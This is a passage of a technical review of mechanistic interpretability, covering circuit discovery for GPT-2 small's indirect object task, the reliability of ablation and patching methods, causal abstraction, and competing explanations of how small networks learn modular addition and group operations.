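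Scores for individual sentences varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that such extremes mostly arise because the score divides by the full model's own effect, which is sometimes tiny. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit scores 10,000%, although neither favours one name by much. This explains the outliers well, but it is probably less relevant to the ordinary sentences, where the middle half of the scores still spanned up to 50 percentage points.

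Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. Replacing activations with their averages over three-name sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zero ablation removes that information too, so a circuit would also need the parts that make the model output a name at all. Both tasks are reasonable to study.

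### The criteria as statistical tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns the criteria into three strict tests that a circuit either passes or fails.

The first is equivalence. On a random sentence, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse, within a margin of 10 percentage points. The second is independence. Once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's. The third is minimality. Removing any edge from the circuit should have a larger effect than nearly all removals of edges from random paths added to it, which the study uses as a baseline for how much a useless edge matters.

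The indirect object circuit failed all three tests. About 20% of its edges could be removed without reducing its faithfulness. None of the four circuits found by hand passed every test. The best, an induction circuit in a toy transformer, passed two.

The equivalence test is perhaps too strict for this purpose, because it counts how often the circuit does worse than the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that recovered 99% of the logit difference on every sentence would fail. The study's looser tests compare the circuit with random ones. The circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. However, under one kind of ablation, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. That damage can't measure what the circuit contributes, and the study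 warns against judging circuits by removal alone.

### Patching a direction that does nothing

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching only one direction in a model's activations can mislead. An analyst might try this on the S-inhibition heads' position signal, which has only two values and so could well be encoded in a single direction.

Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input *x*. It has three hidden units with activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit normally affects the output, since the output ignores the first and the second is always zero. Suppose an analyst patches from an input of 3 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. This changes the sum of those units from 1 to 3 but leaves their difference at 1. The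 activations become (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the input had been 3. The patch uses the variation in the first unit to make the second nonzero. It therefore appears to show where the network stores its input, even though neither of those units normally affects the output.

The same thing happens in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 comes between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used optimisation to find a direction in this MLP that appeared to carry the position signal. Patching that direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole MLP raised it by 8%. They then deleted the part of the direction that has no connection to later layers. This should have made no difference if the direction carried the signal, but the reduction shrank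 to 13.5%.

Patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 worked much better. It reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average, and the reduction was still 127.5% after a similar deletion. These results support the claim about the position signal, but they also show that a successful patch is not enough to locate a signal.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of the three-unit network makes the illusory direction look like the working one, so which direction counts as real depends on the choice of axes. The MLP in GPT-2 small might likewise contain two real copies of the signal that normally cancel out. They think this unlikely, because their results suggest that most MLP layers between two communicating parts would then contain such a pair.

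### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues needed a new round of path patching and tailored experiments for each step back from the output. Researchers have since automated much of the search. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) starts at the output and works backwards, ablating one edge at a time and deleting it permanently if the output barely changes. Testing every edge takes a lot of computation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it estimates the effect of each ablation from gradients. According to Wu and colleagues, it can score every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass. A more accurate variant, EAP-IG, repeats the estimate at several points between the original and corrupted inputs. Other methods learn which edges to keep by gradient descent.

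All these methods start from scratch for each behaviour. *MechRL* instead trains a single program to remove edges for twelve behaviours, including four versions of the indirect object task, and then applies it to seven new ones. Without further training, the program found circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges, which contained most of the heads that earlier studies had named. Searching separately for each behaviour still gave better results with less computation.

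Automated methods still need a reliable way to score a circuit. *MechRL* rewards its program for removing edges and penalises it if faithfulness falls below a target. ACDC uses the change in the model's output to decide which edges to delete. If the ablation method or the choice of prompts distorts these measures, the search will select the wrong edges for every behaviour it is run on. Comparing the results with published circuits is a useful check, but it can't reveal parts that the human analysts also missed.

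These searches also leave people to interpret the results. AI agents could do that too, but the indirect object circuit is no longer a good test of whether they can, because an agent that seems to discover the circuit may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes of heads and refers to the published work, which it wrongly attributes to Anthropic.

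### What an ablation search misses

Backups complicate automated search as well as manual analysis. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain why by sorting connections into three kinds of logic gate. An OR gate works if any of its inputs is present, an AND gate works only if all of them are, and an ADDER gate sums their separate contributions.

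The results of a search also depend on which run it starts from. Noising starts from a normal run and corrupts one part, while denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores one part. Suppose two inputs, *a* and *b*, are both 1 in the normal run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Gate | Example | Noising *a* | Denoising *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | max(*a*, *b*) | 1 → 1, no effect | 0 → 1 |
| AND | min(*a*, *b*) | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0, no effect |
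| ADDER | *a* + *b* | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Most automated methods use only noising, so they have difficulty with OR gates. ACDC would delete *a* because removing it changes nothing, then keep *b* because the output now depends on it. If it started with *b*, it would keep *a* instead. EAP estimates each edge's effect in the intact model, so it finds neither. As with the two-part network earlier, a circuit that lacks one of the inputs can still get a perfect faithfulness score.

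Chen and colleagues therefore search in both directions. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. The two searches have to return about the same number of edges, or some will end up in the wrong group. On the indirect object task, the OR gates almost always connected heads with the same function in Wang and colleagues' account, as one would expect if the OR gates are backups, while the AND gates tended to connect heads with different functions. Circuits from the combined search were about as faithful as noising-only circuits of the same size, but removing the combined circuits damaged the behaviour more, so they were more complete.

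Even the combined search may miss some backup name movers, which do little until the main name movers are removed. Denoising copies a backup's activation from a normal run, in which the main name movers were working, so the copied activation may have little effect. To find these backups, the analyst may still have to remove the main name movers first, as Wang and colleagues did.

### Different prompts, different circuits

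The arbitrary choice between *a* and *b* also makes the results unstable. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For indirect object circuits of 1,000 edges, a method that learns which edges to keep had about 90 more disagreements with noising alone than with both directions. The increase was 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. But EAP is consistent partly because it misses OR gates altogether, so agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that a circuit is complete.

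EAP-IG can also return a different circuit for a new sample of the same kind of sentence, as Wu and colleagues note. Their own method produces circuits that overlap across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but the circuits still differ between templates. On a grammar task, circuits for single sentences fell into two groups according to the sentences' templates, with large overlaps within each group and almost none between them. Circuits for the indirect object task also differed between templates. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

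Two circuits with different edges could still do the same thing, so testing a circuit on prompts it was not built for is more informative than comparing edges. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote seven versions of the indirect object task, changing features such as the number of people or the sentence structure. They found a circuit for each version from 600 prompts and tested whether circuits transferred between pairs of related versions. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs transferred in both directions, six transferred in one direction, and one transferred in neither. In two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, three of 14 pairs transferred in both directions.

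A circuit counted as failing to transfer to a set of prompts if it scored worse than the circuit built for them by more than sampling noise could explain, so some of the failures may be small. Transfer in only one direction could mean that one circuit contains the other. The pair of circuits that failed to transfer in either direction is the best evidence that GPT-2 small uses more than one mechanism for this task.

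Rai and colleagues also show that a single circuit can hide such differences. In Llama, they searched for one circuit using an equal mixture of addition problems and prompts about which object was in which box. This combined circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, while the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. Most of the combined circuit's edges came from one or the other of the two separate circuits. The same could happen with an ordinary dataset if its sentences require different mechanisms, and an average faithfulness score would not show it.

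### One mechanism behind many circuits

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that some of this variety is superficial. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to predict "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, then used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five models from Pythia, a family of open language models.

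The circuits looked different for common and rare tokens, but also between repeated searches on the same kind of token. Edges found only in one frequency band's circuit usually helped in the other bands too. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also didn't disrupt the computation. The researchers conclude that a search picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the method told the two mechanisms apart.

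This is a convincing explanation of why circuits differ between random seeds, but it applies less well to the results on paraphrases. Makou and colleagues did not test the indirect object task, and making a token rarer is a smaller change than adding a third person to the sentence. They also use transfer to test whether two circuits share a mechanism, and the indirect object circuits often failed that test. To settle this, someone would have to swap activations between versions of the indirect object task, as Makou and colleagues did between frequency bands.

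### A sentence the algorithm can't handle

The evidence for what particular heads do is much stronger than the evidence for a complete algorithm. On sentences from the original templates, several kinds of experiment support the claims that the name movers copy names and that the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers' attention. It is less certain how the model does the task more generally, and one experiment by Wang and colleagues shows a limit of their three-step account.

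The circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, so "Interpretability in the Wild" predicted that repeating both names would cause mistakes. Each test passage said that John and Mary went to a store, mentioned Mary again in a middle sentence, and broke off just before naming the person to whom John gave some milk. The model wrongly rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without the middle sentence. When the middle sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the mistakes.

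The prediction was right, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. The algorithm discards every name that appears twice, and both names do here, so it has no name left to output. But the model still preferred "Mary" more than three-quarters of the time. The S-inhibition heads were attending to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which the published account does not cover.

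## A tiny XOR network with many valid explanations

GPT-2 small is far too large for anyone to check every possible explanation of how it picks out the indirect object. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output. They trained it on inputs of 0 and 1 with a little random noise added, and it learned the task perfectly.

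They wanted to know whether only one explanation would pass the usual tests, so they searched for explanations in two ways. The first was to find a circuit and then interpret it, roughly as Wang and colleagues did. The second was to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Both searches found many explanations that passed.

### Starting from the circuit

The network has only 18 connections, which form about 262,000 possible subsets. Méloux and colleagues enumerated the circuits and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 that computed XOR without error.

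That number somewhat overstates the disagreement. Accuracy was the only test, so a circuit with a useless extra connection counts separately from the same circuit without it. Tests of minimality and completeness would probably rule out some of the 85 circuits.

The researchers then tried to interpret each circuit by labelling its neurons as logic gates. Working forward from the inputs, they looked for ways to split each neuron's activations into a low group, meaning 0, and a high group, meaning 1. Often more than one split was possible. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs has an activation of 0, 1, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if only 0 counts as low, and an AND gate if only 2 counts as high. A label was valid if it was consistent with the labels of the neurons that fed into it. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

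Many of these interpretations probably differ in only one or two labels, because each neuron's options multiply the number of combinations. Six neurons with three acceptable labels each would allow 729. However, the researchers did not count interpretations that only swapped 0 and 1, and they missed any in which several neurons together represent one gate.

### Starting from the algorithm

The second search relies on causal abstraction, a formal relation between a network and a simpler algorithm. It requires a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, such as "both inputs are 1". If the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, changing an activation and then translating the result into the algorithm's variables gives the same answer as translating first and then making the matching change in the algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations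 Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, so a useful abstraction also has to be simpler than the circuit.

Researchers usually test the relation with interchange interventions, which apply activation patching to both the network and the algorithm. The analyst runs the network on two inputs and copies the activations thought to represent one variable from the second run into the first, then copies the same variable between the matching runs of the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Causal scrubbing, a related test, replaces activations with ones from randomly chosen inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent.

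Two simple algorithms for XOR show how this works:

- **Neither:** check whether both inputs are 0 and whether both are 1, then output 1 if neither is true.
- **Either:** check whether only *a* is 1 and whether only *b* is 1, then output 1 if either is true.

The two algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. A small ReLU network can pass the test for both. Its first layer computes *p* = ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*) and *q* = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), and keeps a copy of *a*, called *c*. Its second layer computes *r* = ReLU(*c* − *p* − *q*) and *s* = ReLU(1 − *c* − *p* − *q*). The output is *r* + *s*, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1.

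| Inputs *a*, *b* | *p* (both 0) | *q* (both 1) | *c* (copy of *a*) | *r* (only *a*) | *s* (only *b*) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To test the "neither" algorithm, an analyst could run the network on (0, 1) and replace *q* with its value from (1, 1). Both *r* and *s* become 0, so the output falls from 1 to 0. The algorithm also outputs 0, because "both inputs are 1" is now true. To test the "either" algorithm, the analyst could run (0, 1) again and replace *r* with its value from (1, 0). Both *r* and *s* are then 1 and the output still counts as 1, which matches the algorithm's output. The network and the algorithms also match on all the other swaps, so both algorithms score 100%.

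Here one explanation describes the first layer and the other describes the second, so a full account would include both. Méloux and colleagues would still count them as incompatible, because the two describe different algorithms for the same behaviour. Some of the conflicts in their trained network may be of this kind.

Méloux and colleagues tested equivalents of these two algorithms on that network and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique. They also listed 56 formulas for XOR that are at most three steps deep, most of which they did not test. They note that interchange accuracy is weaker than full causal abstraction, which has to account for every part of the network. Interchange accuracy can ignore neurons outside the mapping.

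### Bigger networks, more tasks

Larger networks had more valid explanations. When the researchers trained networks on single logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. A network with five neurons in each hidden layer has 40 connections and about a trillion subsets of them, so the researchers had to skip the densest circuits. The true counts are therefore higher.

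Training one network to compute several gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the researchers added tasks, up to about four, and then did not change significantly. Large language models have far more neurons than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it is hard to predict which effect would dominate.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search the whole network, but they found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers that reproduced those layers' output. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could be combined with any of these, so if the whole network has one working circuit of this kind, it has at least 3,209.

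### When the mapping does the work

So far, each variable in an algorithm has corresponded to particular neurons. But a network might spread a variable across many neurons, so researchers often transform a layer's activations before looking for it. They apply a reversible function called an alignment map, swap values among the transformed variables, and then convert the result back into activations. Most studies restrict the map to linear functions, which in practice means rotating the axes.

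The definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without it, any algorithm for a task can align perfectly with any network that does the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
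3. Every layer has some setting of its activations that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a unique pattern of activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input and compute the values of the algorithm's variables. After a swap, it can produce activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires, so the map does the computation that the analyst wanted to find in the network.

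These assumptions don't always hold. For instance, the second layer of the small ReLU network above has the same activations, (0, 0), for inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no map could recover from that layer which of the two the network received. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, if one ignores floating-point rounding.

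A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it, so they also trained maps on real networks. One experiment used the indirect object task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm had a single variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the larger models learned the task, but with nonlinear maps the algorithm aligned perfectly with models of every size before any training, when their weights were random. These untrained models could not do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

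The practical results had limits. On a different task, comparing pairs of vectors, one of the three algorithms never got far above 50% accuracy, apparently because the map was not powerful enough. On the indirect object task, a map trained with one set of names did poorly on sentences with new names, which suggests that it had memorised how to handle particular names rather than found a general mechanism.

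### What a linearity limit buys

Restricting the map to linear functions allows the test to fail, because a rotation can't perform an arbitrary computation that the network doesn't. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps approached perfect alignment only late in training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model had learned anything.

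However, this safeguard assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly, which is part of what the analyst is trying to find out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way. But it reports no known example, as of its publication, of a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, so the linear assumption may be a reasonable starting point for those models.

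Linear maps aren't always safe either. Sutter and colleagues found that they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may also have been learning part of the task. The misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small was linear too. Sutter and colleagues suspect their results favour linear representations but say they can't justify this formally. They also know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in a nonlinear map in exchange for higher accuracy.

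### How hard it is to find a circuit

Exhaustive search would take too long on large networks, but a better algorithm might avoid it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study which searches an efficient algorithm could complete on every possible multilayer perceptron. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

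| Question | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit below a given size? | Intractable | Intractable, and probably harder |
| Is there a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output? | Intractable | Intractable |
| Is there a small set of neurons that produces a chosen output when patched? | Intractable | Intractable |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | Intractable | Intractable |
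| Which sufficient circuit has at least one known essential neuron? | Efficient | Unknown |

The intractability results depend on standard conjectures, mainly that P is not equal to NP. The difficulty remains even for shallow networks. Accepting a nearly minimal circuit doesn't help much either, because no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding one within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

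The main workable substitute is the kind of circuit in the last row of the table, which Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimal. It reproduces the output, and the analyst knows at least one neuron whose removal would break it, but the rest may include any number of useless neurons. They argue that ACDC, which removes parts one at a time, is well suited to finding such circuits, and that this explains why its results can look good without being minimal or holding for other inputs.

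There are two other ways around the difficulty. When the first three questions concern a single input, analysts can translate them into satisfiability problems, which involve determining whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Existing programs often solve these problems well in practice. Analysts can also efficiently check whether a behaviour survives the removal of any few neurons from a small chosen set, which would help them find backups.

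These programs succeed even though satisfiability is intractable in the worst case, so worst-case results don't establish how hard it is to find circuits in a typical network. Adolfi and colleagues prove several of their results by constructing networks that encode hard problems about graphs. A trained network could be easier to search. For example, if it contains many redundant circuits, a simple search is more likely to find one. But each of those circuits is a potential rival explanation, so finding one is less conclusive.

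Adolfi and colleagues doubt that circuits in real networks are easy to find, because existing search methods give inconsistent results. But this inconsistency is weak evidence that the search is hard, since the work on the indirect object circuit shows that much of it comes from the choice of ablation and prompts.

### Whether one explanation is necessary

Some researchers would say a unique explanation is unnecessary. If two explanations are equally useful for predicting and controlling a network's behaviour, an engineer can use either one. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

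This is a good reply if the explanations agree wherever someone will rely on them. An analyst can check this in the XOR network by trying all four combinations of inputs, but two explanations of a language model could agree on every tested prompt and differ on an unusual one. The reply also doesn't help someone who wants to know which neurons to monitor, since the explanations may place the same variable in different parts of the network.

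Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation. This would rule out circuits with useless parts, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra neuron is enough reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

Testing on new inputs seems more promising. It exposed the alignment maps that had memorised names, and it doesn't require judging which explanation is simplest. The XOR network is poorly suited to this test because, apart from noise, there are no new inputs left. Researchers have also proposed rival algorithms for networks trained on modular addition and other group operations, which have many more inputs on which the explanations could disagree.

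## Modular addition and the disputed algorithms for group operations

Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock, where ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock. With a modulus of *p*, the numbers run from 0 to *p* − 1, and the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by *p*. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave what looked like a complete account of how one small transformer performs modular addition. Later work found networks that do it differently, and two groups of researchers inferred different algorithms from the same kind of network trained on a related task.

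### Adding by rotation

The algorithm places the numbers round a circle, so that adding *b* means rotating by *b* steps. Each number *a* becomes two values, cos(2π*ka*/*p*) and sin(2π*ka*/*p*). The whole number *k* is the frequency, which sets how far round the circle each step goes. The network combines the values for *a* and *b* using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

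sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

It then gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

For example, take *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. With *k* = 1, the cosines for 3 and 5 are −0.90 and −0.22, and the sines are 0.43 and −0.97. The identities give a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78 for the sum, which is the point on the circle for the number 1. The scores are:

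| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours on the circle. Each frequency puts different numbers next to each other, so the wrong answers' high scores at some frequencies are cancelled by low scores at others when the network adds them up. Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is large. Nanda and colleagues used a modulus of 113, where an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35.

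### The evidence from one transformer

Their transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those pairs quickly but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it suddenly began answering nearly all of them correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

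The trained network's embeddings contained only six sizable frequencies, and later parts of the network made substantial use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The neurons' activations along those directions closely matched the cosine and sine of the sum, as the identities require, with 93–98% of the variance explained. The formula for the scores explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

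The ablation results were consistent with this. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. This suggests that the other frequencies were mostly left over from memorisation. The loss computed from only the five frequencies also began to fall well before the network improved on unseen pairs, so the circuit had been forming gradually before accuracy suddenly changed.

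Four more networks with different random starting weights also fitted the account, each with its own three or four frequencies. Nanda and colleagues concluded that all their networks that learned the task with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) used some variation of the algorithm. But in a network trained on 80% of the pairs, the formula explained only 64% of the variance in the logits.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, still presents the trigonometric identities as the algorithm these networks learn.

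### How a ReLU layer multiplies

The identities require multiplication, which a ReLU neuron can't do directly. An attention head can multiply, because it scales the information it copies by the attention weight. Two of the four heads did this, each for one frequency. The MLP layer had to compute the remaining products.

Nanda and colleagues described this step by fitting formulas to it. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula containing products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained at least 85% of the variance in activation. Replacing those neurons with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%. The formulas were good approximations, but they didn't explain how a sum cut off at zero can behave like a product. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes this criticism and proposes an answer. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu,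 Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) summarises the answer as numerical integration, which approximates an integral by adding up values at many points.

In a simple version, each neuron adds a wave for *a* to a wave for *b*, each shifted by an amount called its phase, and sets negative sums to zero. Its output weights form another wave, whose phase is the sum of the first two. A single neuron's output looks little like the right score, but if many neurons have phases spread evenly round the circle, their errors cancel and the average is a multiple of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*). No neuron needs to multiply anything, because the product appears only when the outputs are combined. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that when the phases are random, the probability of getting the right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

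### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the trigonometric algorithm the clock and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention to always weight the two numbers equally. These networks also arranged the numbers in circles but combined them by a different method, which the researchers named the pizza.

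The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle. When *p* = 7, the numbers 3 and 5 lie three-sevenths and five-sevenths of the way round, so the direction of their midpoint is four-sevenths of a turn. Doubling that angle gives eight-sevenths of a turn, which is equivalent to one-seventh, the position of 1. Some pairs with the same sum have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre, but doubling the angle turns this half-turn difference into a full turn. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, as if the disc were cut into slices. ReLUs can double an angle approximately, because two ReLUs can compute an absolute value and |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*.

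If the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. The pizza's score therefore has an extra factor:

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

In the example, this factor is 0.62, 0.22 and 0.90 for the three frequencies. The right answer's total falls from 3 to 1.75, and the highest total among the wrong answers rises from −0.5 to 0.22.

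Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with fixed attention and compared both formulas with its logits. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula explained 75%. Since the network was not running the clock, a fairly good fit is weak evidence for an algorithm. They also measured how small changes in each number's embedding affected the logits. The pizza algorithm adds the two embeddings, so a change to either has the same effect, whereas in the clock algorithm the effect of changing one depends on the other. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in this network and 33% in one with ordinary attention.

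Most networks with ordinary attention and clean circles did use the clock, so the account of Nanda and colleagues' own transformer largely stands, but these results weaken the claim that networks learn this algorithm in general. As the researchers gradually increased attention strength, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Some networks seemed to use one method for some frequencies and the other for the rest. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had clean circles, and the share was 6–12% with two to four layers. The networks without clean circles also answered correctly, but Zhong and colleagues left most of them unexplained.

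### From addition to shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group. Doing two shuffles in a row has the same effect as some single shuffle, though unlike in addition, the order matters. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to name the single shuffle that matches two given shuffles done in order. They proposed that the clock is one case of an algorithm that works for every group.

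Their algorithm uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element of the group so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. The proposed network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate *c*. The score for *c* is the trace of the final matrix, which is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. The trace is largest when *c* is correct, because the matrices then cancel out. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is twice the clock's score.

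The main network for shuffles used two representations. One records only whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other, called the standard representation, uses four-by-four matrices. The traces of these representations explained 85% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits lowered the loss by 70%. The embeddings consisted almost entirely of entries from the representations' matrices. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the activations that matched the standard matrix of the combined shuffle, the network did worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that matched *a* or *b* alone had no effect.

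This looks like strong evidence that the network multiplies matrices, but the part for the combined shuffle accounted for only 11% of the variance in the relevant neurons' activations, while the parts for *a* and *b* accounted for 77%. The researchers worked out how ReLUs could do the multiplication for only one representation, the even-or-odd one, where each matrix is a single number.

Chughtai and colleagues also used the algorithm to test universality, the idea that different training runs lead to the same solution. Networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four random seeds each, all seemed to fit the algorithm. But even with the same data and architecture, different runs learned different representations, and different numbers of them. They call this weak universality, meaning that the networks share a family of circuits but each learns its own selection. In modular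 addition, this selection is the set of frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains that each neuron's random starting weights determine which frequency it learns.

### Elimination by cosets

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu et al., 2023) repeated the experiment on shuffles of five and six cards and found a different algorithm. According to the paper, each neuron checks for one possible effect of the combined shuffle, such as moving the card in position 1 to position 5. This happens if the first shuffle moves that card to some intermediate position and the second moves the card there to position 5. The neuron assigns the numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 to the five intermediate positions. It takes the number for the position where the first shuffle puts the card and subtracts the number for the position from which the second shuffle moves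 a card to position 5.

If the first shuffle moves the card to position 4 and the second takes the card from position 4, the neuron's total is 2 − 2 = 0. If the second takes the card from position 2 instead, the total is 2 + 2 = 4 and the neuron fires. A mismatch can also give a negative total, which the ReLU sets to zero, so another neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases. Together, such neurons can rule out every wrong shuffle. The shuffles that move a given card to a given position form a coset, a shifted copy of a smaller group inside the whole group.

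The inputs to most neurons were almost perfectly constant within each coset. Removing the neurons that didn't fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if the two must cancel. Replacing the ReLUs with absolute values, which respond to both kinds of mismatch, lowered the loss, a result the matrix account had not predicted.

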